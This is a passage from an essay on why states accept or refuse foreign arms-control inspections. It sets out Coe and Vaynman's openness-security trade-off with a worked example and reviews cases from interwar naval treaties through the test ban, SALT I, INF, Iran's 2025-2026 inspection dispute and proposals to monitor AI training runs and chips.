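4. If the programme succeeds, everyone learns of it, because the host wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, the verifier may or may not detect the attempt before the next round.

"Conflict" covers any costly response to the host's arming, including invasion, sanctions, support for a coup and a matching arms build-up.

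Opening up to inspectors makes the verifier more likely to detect an arms programme. It may also improve the verifier's prospects in a conflict with the host, because inspectors can recruit agents or note the coordinates of a bunker.

Without a deal, the host stays closed and arms, and the verifier either tolerates this or starts a conflict. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that the host stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and the verifier would then offer it less. The host isn't trying to hide its arms programme, since both sides already know that it is arming.

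A deal lets both sides avoid arming and conflict. The verifier shares the benefit by making the host better offers as long as it does not arm, and stops if it catches the host cheating. For some weapons, satellites and spies catch cheating often enough to deter it, so the host can stay closed. For others, the two sides need inspections, with a level of openness that satisfies both.

A state must be open enough to inspection that cheating would not be worthwhile. The faster it could arm and the greater the advantage new arms would bring, the more open it must be. A complete ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons matter more when the other side expects none.

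Openness must also be low enough that the verifier would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. The host cannot rely on a promise not to exploit it, because the verifier has more to gain by breaking that promise as its prospects in a conflict improve.

If the verifier needs more access to deter cheating than the host can safely give, no deal is possible. Any access that would reassure the verifier would also tempt it to attack, so even a host that obeys the treaty would refuse it.

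### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but the two conditions are Coe and Vaynman's. To keep the arithmetic short, each amount is given as its value at the start of the next round.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 points over the life of the relationship. If conflict breaks out while the host is closed, the verifier can expect 60 points and the host 30, and the fighting destroys the other 10. With new arms, the host could expect 90. Each attempt to build them uses up half a point and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Satellites and spies would detect an attempt 20 per cent of the time.

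By cheating, the host gets a 10 per cent chance of rising from 30 points to 90. That chance is worth 6 points, or 5.5 after the cost. Against this, the host risks its reward for complying, which can be at most the 10 points that peace saves. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the verifier detects it. If τ is the probability of detection, compliance pays when

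(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 5.5.

This requires τ to be at least 50 per cent. Satellites and spies reach only 20, so the host has to open up.

Each side must also do at least as well under the deal as it could by breaking it. A host that expelled the inspectors and started arming could expect 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 − 0.5 = 35.5 points. A verifier that attacked could expect 60 points, plus whatever the inspections had added to that figure. The two sides have only 100 points to share, so for the deal to hold, inspections may add at most 100 − 60 − 35.5 = 4.5 points.

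Finally, suppose that each increase of ten percentage points in detection above 20 percent also reveals collateral information, which raises the verifier's prospects in a conflict by a fixed number of points and lowers the host's by the same number.

| Points of advantage per ten percentage points of detection | Minimum detection that deters cheating | Maximum the host can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
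|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 52% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 54% | 65% | Yes |
| 1.25 | 55% | 56% | Barely |
| 1.5 | 56% | 50% | No |

Most of the change is in the maximum. The minimum rises slightly because openness weakens the host in a conflict, which makes new arms more valuable to it. In the last row, inspections that detected 56 per cent of attempts would deter the host, but they would also give the verifier 5.4 points of advantage, enough to make attacking its better option. The host therefore refuses the inspections on offer, even though it would have kept a safe deal.

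### When a deal is always possible

If inspections reveal nothing of military use (the first row of the table), Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose the host could arm quickly and the verifier could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the verifier would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. While the deal held, both sides would save the cost of arming and conflict. Because both gain, a deal is possible even if monitoring is somewhat imperfect.

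"Always" depends on strong assumptions. Enough access must guarantee detection, which is easier to believe of a missile factory than of a few vials or a piece of software. The verifier must be able to offer concessions worth as much to the host as the weapons it gives up. Monitoring must also be cheap. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a high enough cost could prevent a deal even without the trade-off, though they suspect this is rare.

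The main model has one host and one verifier, but the appendix extends it to two states that can each arm and inspect the other. They can make a deal only if the trade-off is mild enough for both. Equal inspection rights therefore do not make an agreement possible when one side has much more to lose from being inspected.

The model better explains why a host would refuse inspectors than why it would then stay disarmed. In the model, the host arms if there is no deal, but Iraq had given up its weapons and still obstructed the inspections. Sanctions and the threat of attack may explain Iraq's restraint, but Coe and Vaynman count these as forms of conflict, and their game ends when conflict begins.

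### Secrets beside the weapon

How much a verifier learns by accident depends partly on what it has to inspect. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on making that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and requires a few large plants. Building the weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. To verify the second ban, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

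How much an inspection reveals also depends on who runs the site. Inspectors at a civilian plant in a country with a free press learn little they could not have read. If the army owns the plant and also protects the government, the same visit may reveal corruption or dissent among officers, or the state of other weapons. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with the item the treaty limits.

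In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe trace much of this problem to technology. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so they compare technologies on two other properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical features such as size, on how differently the two versions are made and deployed, and on how fast a state could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and the more integrated the technology is, the more unrelated secrets they see when they do.

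They applied both measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, and found four patterns:

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements relied on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

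Space weapons show why the last combination is difficult. A net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a device for disabling satellites, so a verifier would have to examine it closely. But the same industry builds satellites for both armies and telephone companies. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

The pattern fits the model well, but it does not prove that the trade-off caused it. Drones and cyber weapons are recent, so states have had less time to negotiate over them than over warships. Vaynman and Volpe set political factors aside to isolate the effect of technology, but they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

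### Better sensors can mean better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that better sensors sometimes make arms control harder, because the information used to check compliance can also help an attacker. Vaynman judges a new technology by how it affects what a state can see without the host's help, whether the verifier can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and whether the technology also helps a cheat to hide.

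In the worked example, a satellite that raised detection from 20 to 60 per cent without the host's help would make inspections unnecessary. If inspectors brought a camera that recorded the whole building in finer detail, they would catch more cheating but also learn more about everything else, and the most access the host could allow might fall below the least the verifier needs. A cheaper way to build weapons in an ordinary workshop would reduce detection, so the verifier would have to ask for more access.

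*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance, and then monitor, any training run (the process by which an AI model learns from data) that uses more than a set amount of computation. Large training clusters are fairly easy to find because their thousands of chips need power, cooling and networking. However, one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

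Daley mainly argues that restricted access and demands for assurance reinforce each other. A host that fears espionage limits the data it provides, so the verifier is less sure that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's capital use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of espionage.

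AI analysis speeds up the cycle by extracting more information from the same data. An analyst who combines a series of harmless-looking totals with power consumption, hiring and satellite images might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The host must also consider what future systems could infer from data that the verifier stores today.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum keeps rising while the maximum keeps falling. Daley shows how this could happen, but relies on historical analogy and does not show that the cycle must continue until no deal is left. The demands might instead settle at a level both sides can accept. To slow the cycle, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means separating the answer about compliance from all other information and letting the host check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Daley concedes that whether this can work against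 a hostile state is still conjecture.

Daley seems to disagree with Coe and Vaynman about a state that is close to a decisive lead. Daley thinks that if a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal without the trade-off is possible however great the temptation, but only because the other side can compensate the leader. It is hard to think of a concession worth as much as lasting dominance, so Daley's conclusion seems more realistic.

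### Politics at home

Governments may also fail to agree because they are divided internally. In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher examines the nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. In a later essay, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Gallagher objects more broadly to treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence.

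Daley draws on Gallagher's history to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a cheat could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions that most favoured the cheat, then argue that any remaining possibility of cheating was reason to reject a ban.

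Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, both governments could accept the monitoring that the most sceptical faction demanded. This is a good answer for sceptics whom some level of monitoring would satisfy, but it does not cover people who oppose the treaty itself. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. *The politics of verification*, a book chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites an analysis which found that many of the officials involved opposed the idea of a ban, so more access would not have won them over.

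Domestic politics can also lead a state to refuse inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders in the 1980s came to believe that their generals resisted inspections largely to hide disorder and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame." Inspections threatened the generals' standing at home, even if they revealed little that would matter in a war.

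### Commercial secrets

A company may want to keep inspectors out even if its government has nothing to fear from them. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that made the negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention fail.

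In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness harms the host only by worsening its prospects in a conflict, so the model leaves out the theft of trade secrets. A stolen industrial process may cost the host a great deal of money without helping anyone attack it. That loss would have the same effect as very expensive monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman accept could block a deal on its own. Their result that a deal is always possible without the trade-off between openness and security therefore applies less well to biotechnology or AI than to missile silos. However, a government could compensate a company for lost trade secrets, but it cannot compensate itself for losing a war.

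Commercial and military secrets often occur together. When a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists in their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby replied that Lockheed would hardly like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret aircraft workshop. A visitor there could have learned things useful to both a rival manufacturer and an air force.

### Telling real fear from a pretext

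A cheat can also claim to fear espionage, and the claim is hard to refute because honest hosts have the same fear. Governments that demand inspections can be insincere too. SIPRI describes a practice that one historian called "onus-shifting", in which a government proposes something it knows the other side will reject, then blames the other side when it does. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Their chief, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of being accepted.

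The public record is therefore a poor guide to motives. In one compilation that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive monitoring, against 6 of 9 Soviet ones. These counts may overstate how much Washington wanted inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that it sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, expecting to gain the moral high ground when Moscow refused. SIPRI concludes that posturing explains some of the demands and some of the refusals, and that nobody can measure how much. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that states often use arms negotiations to pursue a competitive advantage. A state may demand access to gather intelligence, or refuse it to protect a lead.

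A refusal is evidence of cheating only if cheats refuse more often than honest hosts do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a host is cheating. If 90 per cent of cheats and 80 per cent of honest hosts would refuse an intrusive inspection, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to only 53 per cent. The verifier then offers a safer method that hides unrelated secrets. If 80 per cent of the cheats who refused the first inspection would also refuse this one, but only 20 per cent of the honest hosts who refused the first would, a second refusal raises the probability to about 82 per cent.

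One of the best ways to tell whether a host fears espionage or is cheating is therefore to offer an inspection method that reveals less. A host that really fears espionage should welcome such a method or propose one, while a cheat has to find a new objection because the method would still expose it. But the host must be able to check that the method is as safe as the verifier claims. An honest host that suspects a hidden recorder in the equipment may refuse as readily as a cheat.

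The sites a host closes to inspectors can also suggest whether it is protecting secrets or hiding weapons, since it will close the places where they are. This doesn't help when the secrets and the weapons could be in the same places, and a cheat has good reason to hide weapons among its most sensitive secrets. In Iraq, the palaces and the organisation that guarded Saddam were also plausible places to look for weapons work, so senior American officials read the refusals as evidence of guilt. Until investigators established that Iraq had no weapons to hide, the pattern of refusals was not good evidence that it was acting out of fear for the regime. Openness elsewhere also proves little. Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, which Coe and Vaynman take as a sign that it did not reject inspection on principle. But it had no military secrets to protect there, and a state cheating at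 home could have agreed just as easily.

A verifier can also ask whether its own government could use the information, and whether it would accept the same inspection at home. When Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, American planners had the weapons for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate target information, so Moscow's fear of spying had a real basis. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department all opposed proposing access to every government facility under a chemical weapons treaty, because the United States could not accept such access itself. If a government would refuse its own proposal, it has little reason to treat another state's refusal as proof of guilt. The other state may still be cheating, since a cheat may also have good reason to fear spying.

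The best evidence of why a state refuses inspections is what its leaders say when they do not expect the other side to hear. Saddam's recorded meetings and the Politburo accounts reveal motives that no negotiator would have admitted. Historians usually get such records only after a government has fallen or decades have passed. A verifier that wants them sooner has to spy on the host's leaders, and if the host finds out, it has another reason to keep inspectors away.

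## When have states refused foreign monitoring, and when have they accepted it?

The archives on several older negotiations are now open, so historians can compare what governments told each other about inspections with what their officials wrote in private. The record of the disputes over Iran's nuclear sites and American AI chips consists mostly of public statements, which are weaker evidence of motive.

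The table compares the cases on four points.

| Case | Access requested | What the host feared losing | Could observation from outside replace access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | None | Little | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | Inspection of forces, stocks and factories | The secret of its own weakness | No | No limits |
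| Nuclear test ban, 1958–1963 | Monitoring stations and yearly inspections | Military secrets and target locations | Not for underground tests | A ban that left out underground tests |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Inspection of weapons and factories | Details of missiles and warheads | Not yet | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | None in the end | Little beyond what satellites already saw | Yes, for launchers | Limits on launchers |
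| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1983 | Almost any missile site at any time | Details of permitted weapons | No | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–1987 | Listed sites and one factory exit on each side | Much less | No | A ban with inspections |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Bombed nuclear sites and the uranium stockpile | Targets for further attacks | No | Access to one power plant |
| AI chips, since 2025 | A signal showing where each chip is | Control over its own computers | Only in part | No agreement |

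### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and guns of the participants' large warships. They held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, and neither provided for inspections.

The naval treaty's signatories did not need foreign monitoring, because a battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually stood in an open yard. Coe and Vaynman cite the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of a new battleship or submarine from one source or another. French officials thought it would be hard to lay a keel secretly. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly over the treaty's weight limit, but the Admiralty expected to notice large violations and thought small ones unimportant.

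Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. British officials regarded every German man of military age as a potential soldier. They also worried that France could draft skilled mechanics from civilian trades and expand its air force almost at once. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian production ended and military production began.

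Inspectors could have settled many of these doubts. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both the British and the French thought the supervision had worked. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice. France insisted that any general agreement on land and air forces include inspections, which would have required Britain to admit inspectors too.

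The British government feared that foreign inspectors would discover how little war material it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that French inspectors who saw the low stocks would stop believing the promise. American officials also worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

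An inspector would only have needed to know that British stocks were below the agreed ceiling, but an ordinary count would also have shown how far below. This simple form of leakage gave an honest host a reason to refuse.

The case fits Coe and Vaynman's model imperfectly. In the model, openness hurts the host by helping the verifier in a conflict between them. Britain feared that France, a friend it was not preparing to fight, would lose confidence in it and that the alliances holding Germany back would weaken. The American fear about the Philippines is closer to the model.

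Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had simply limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones, but found little support for this in the records. Governments argued about the distinction, but each described the weapons it most relied on as defensive.

### The test-ban talks

American officials began studying the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. The report then considered which side would gain more from "collateral" information, such as the quality of equipment and training. It recommended restricting inspections to protect American information, even though only unrestricted access could force full Soviet disclosure.

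The test ban turned this general problem into an argument about numbers. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the argument to a conference of Western and Soviet experts in Geneva in 1958. The experts agreed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from a distance, but an underground test was harder to identify because it looked much like an earthquake on a seismometer. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards, while an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations. When the signal was too faint to show the direction, somebody had to visit the site.

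The number of visits therefore depended on how many faint events would go unexplained. The conference recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. Soviet experts expected it to leave about 20 unexplained events a year equivalent to five kilotons or more, while the Americans expected up to 100. The West wanted every such event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

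New American data then made earthquakes look much harder to tell apart from explosions. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated how well a network could detect them, and much of the demand for access came from these errors.

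Soviet negotiators objected that compulsory inspections would gather information irrelevant to verification, which they called espionage. In private, American analysts took this fear seriously. In a top-secret 1963 paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, they identified military vulnerability as Moscow's main concern, because access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and improve American plans for a strike on Soviet forces. They added that Soviet leaders objected to any rival authority on their soil.

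The two sides moved closer during the nuclear test ban talks. The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections a year in early 1961 to between 8 and 10 by late 1962, and offered to hold most of them in a part of Siberia that rarely had earthquakes. The Soviet Union had suggested three a year, withdrew the offer, and returned to two or three after the Cuban missile crisis. It also proposed sealed automatic seismometers, nicknamed "black boxes", and agreed that foreigners could help install them. The boxes were an early attempt to replace inspectors, who might observe other things, with instruments that would record little besides ground movement.

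Accounts differ on the final gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspections. Daley describes a Soviet offer of three inspections a year against an American request for seven. Richards and Zavales report that Kennedy asked Khrushchev for 8 to 10 and Khrushchev offered two or three. In their account, seven and three were the numbers of black boxes under discussion in January 1963. Both accounts are right if Washington later reduced its request to seven inspections.

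The difference between three and seven inspections could have affected the chance of catching a cheat. American research in 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 unexplained events a year above the size then under discussion. If there were 15, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit always exposed a test, then three visits would find a single secret test 20 per cent of the time and seven visits 47 per cent. If four of the events were tests, three visits would find at least one 64 per cent of the time and seven visits 95 per cent. A state that needed a series of tests would therefore have run a serious risk of being caught even with three inspections.

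Fear of espionage explains why Moscow disliked inspections, but it doesn't explain the final numbers well, since it is hard to see why three visits would have been safe for the Soviet Union and seven too dangerous. The route, the equipment and the choice of site would have affected leaks of secret information more than four extra visits to Siberia would.

Richards and Zavales judge that even if the governments had agreed on the number of inspections, a complete test ban would not have had enough support in the US Congress to be ratified. The two sides instead signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no verification provisions because each side assumed that its own sensors would be enough.

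Events after the 1963 treaty are a problem for the theory that the need for intrusive access was the main obstacle to a complete test ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network. No complete ban followed soon afterwards, and states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that an extensive underground programme continued, and better monitoring could not produce a ban while the military still wanted to test.

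### How satellites made SALT I possible

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it had fewer weapons and a freeze would have kept it behind.

American officials were also reluctant to accept the inspections. They noted that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal sensitive information about American designs. They decided that opening missile factories to inspectors was against the national interest, but that they could not verify the freeze without doing so. One senior official later said that inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. At one stage the Soviet Union itself proposed inspecting declared missiles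 and the factories that made them, so neither country had a fixed position on openness.

Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missile forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, arguing that Washington dropped its demand for inspections once it could count Soviet missile silos and submarines from orbit. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) also describes satellite surveillance as a replacement for inspections in some agreements.

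The freeze would have covered missiles, but SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see launchers much more reliably than missiles. This allowed the negotiators to avoid inspections, but the limit did not directly restrict spare missiles stored in warehouses.

The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and at first it considered photography from orbit just as illegal. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter on the verification of arms agreements, it dropped the objection in 1963 without official explanation. It probably did so because Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. American officials made the change easier by saying nothing in public about their pictures of Soviet territory until 1978.

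The treaties protected national technical means against interference but never defined them. Washington did not want to list its secret sensors, and an incomplete list might have left some unprotected. American negotiators believed Moscow did not want to recognise the listening posts the United States ran in third countries. Soviet lawyers maintained that observation beyond the needs of a treaty was unlawful, although in practice nobody could separate a photograph's use for verification from its use for spying.

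Satellite pictures were the most important source for American nuclear target planning. SALT I was still acceptable because the spying was already happening, and the treaty added little to what each side could learn. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the danger comes from the extra information that a deal reveals.

Telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test, caused more trouble. The other side could intercept it to work out how heavy a load the missile could carry, which the later SALT II treaty restricted. The same data helped to estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not restrict. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through its own spies how much the Americans could read. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but did not define exactly what counted as impeding it. In 1984 President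 Reagan accused Moscow of breaking this rule.

Monitored states could block telemetry collection much more easily than satellite photography. They could simply encrypt the signal, but hiding a missile silo from a camera is hard, and attacking a satellite would be an act of aggression. The chapter suggests that this difficulty is one reason satellite photography won acceptance. States may accept some forms of monitoring because they have no good way to stop them.

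### The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the missiles the superpowers discussed in the 1980s. The Soviet SS-20, which threatened Europe, was smaller than the missiles in silos and travelled on a mobile launcher. Crews could move it at night, so verifying a ban would require inspectors.

In the first round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. One reason for concern was that the same plant made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile it would permit. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors who opened every container to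 find banned missiles would also have studied the permitted ones.

As long as Moscow was certain to refuse foreign inspection, Washington did not have to think much about Soviet inspectors in American factories. Moscow's position changed between 1986 and 1987. Several Soviet agencies concluded that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough". In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive checks to Secretary of State George Shultz. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gate, while his side would let them inside.

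American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors could learn with the same access in the United States. They might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Critics called the old demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors ask to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. In 1988 Major General William Burns, head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that inspections of any place at any time would put national security at unnecessary risk.

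The change in the American position is good evidence for the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States asked for less access once it faced a real prospect of having to admit Soviet inspectors in return. The Soviet Union's offer of more access had not by itself made it less likely to cheat.

Engineers helped the two sides find a more limited form of access. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor the exits of a missile factory, and the laboratory later built a full-scale demonstration site. The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. An X-ray scanner could measure the second stage through a closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving the factory without seeing the rest of its design.

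Soviet officials had to rely on American experts to explain the CargoScan scanner, and they watched it closely. They later complained that it recorded images several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. Even a sensor with a narrow purpose was a risk to the host if it exceeded its agreed limits.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors could check the other's initial declarations, watch missiles being destroyed, confirm that sites had closed and make short-notice inspections. Each side could also continuously monitor the exits of one factory in the other's territory. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this in return for keeping inspectors out of some American sites, and they were still bargaining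 over which sites to exclude less than a month before the signing.

Coe and Vaynman use the two rounds as a natural comparison because the weapons and countries were the same but the inspections had become safer. But Gorbachev also came to power between the rounds, and his government decided that many of its secrets were merely embarrassing. Egel and Vaynman note that earlier Soviet leaders had also feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the system. A leader who wants a treaty for economic or political reasons may be more willing to call its inspections harmless. The comparison therefore does not show how much the new inspection method changed the Soviet position.

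### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the law took effect in early July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the arrangement void in November after the agency's board passed a resolution against the country. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

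The agency wants to return to the bombed sites and find out what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent enriched. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. According to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Newsday, 2026), inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 strikes, and its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent.

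Iran's sharpest accusation is against the agency itself. In early November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Russia Today that Grossi had in effect become part of the enemy and was passing it information, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*. Iran also wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep its work confidential and make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the information.

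The accusation by the head of Iran's nuclear programme does not prove that the agency leaked anything. Grossi had argued in June 2025 that the decision to attack Iran was political and did not follow from the agency's reports. But Iran could fear the agency's data even if no employee leaked it, because the agency reports to its member states, and two of them had bombed the sites. The agency's report of 13 November, which recorded Iran's appeal for confidentiality, was confidential, but the Associated Press had seen it by the day the agency circulated it.

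The information the agency needs is also unusually dangerous to the host. An inspector at a bombed plant would learn which strikes had worked, and one who found the enriched uranium would know where to aim another strike. In the missile factory, engineers could separate the banned missile from the secrets around it, but in Iran the uranium's location is both a military secret and a central part of the compliance question.

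Iran has also given other reasons. In August 2026 Eslami demanded an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In September Iran told the agency that expecting normal inspections under attack was "irrational", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). By November it was refusing even to discuss monitoring while President Trump threatened further strikes. It also declared a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

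The agency has answered that the gap in its knowledge is a proliferation concern that needs urgent attention, and that its staff could return at short notice. It has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for their return. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). These answers address Iran's duties and the practical arrangements, but they give Iran no reason to believe that the United States or Israel would not use what inspectors found.

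Several apparent openings did not lead to inspections. In June 2026 Grossi said inspectors would visit the bombed sites, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied it (Cumhuriyet, *İran’dan UAEA’ya yalanlama*, 2026). A news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards also denied that a memorandum then under discussion would let inspectors in (The Jerusalem Post, *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*).

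Access had not improved by late November. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

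Iran has been attacked, so its fear of attack is real, but it may also have something to hide. The agency is increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared only in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. A state would keep inspectors away from its uranium whether it wanted to protect it from bombs or turn it into weapons.

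Bushehr, the site still open to inspectors, is undamaged and in a well-known location, and its fuel comes from Russia. Iran reveals little by admitting inspectors there, so their access does not show what it intends to do with the missing stockpile.

### Chips that report their location, and copied models

In China's dispute with the United States over AI chips, the monitor would be inside the host's own equipment. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the rules. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on the most advanced exported chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks.

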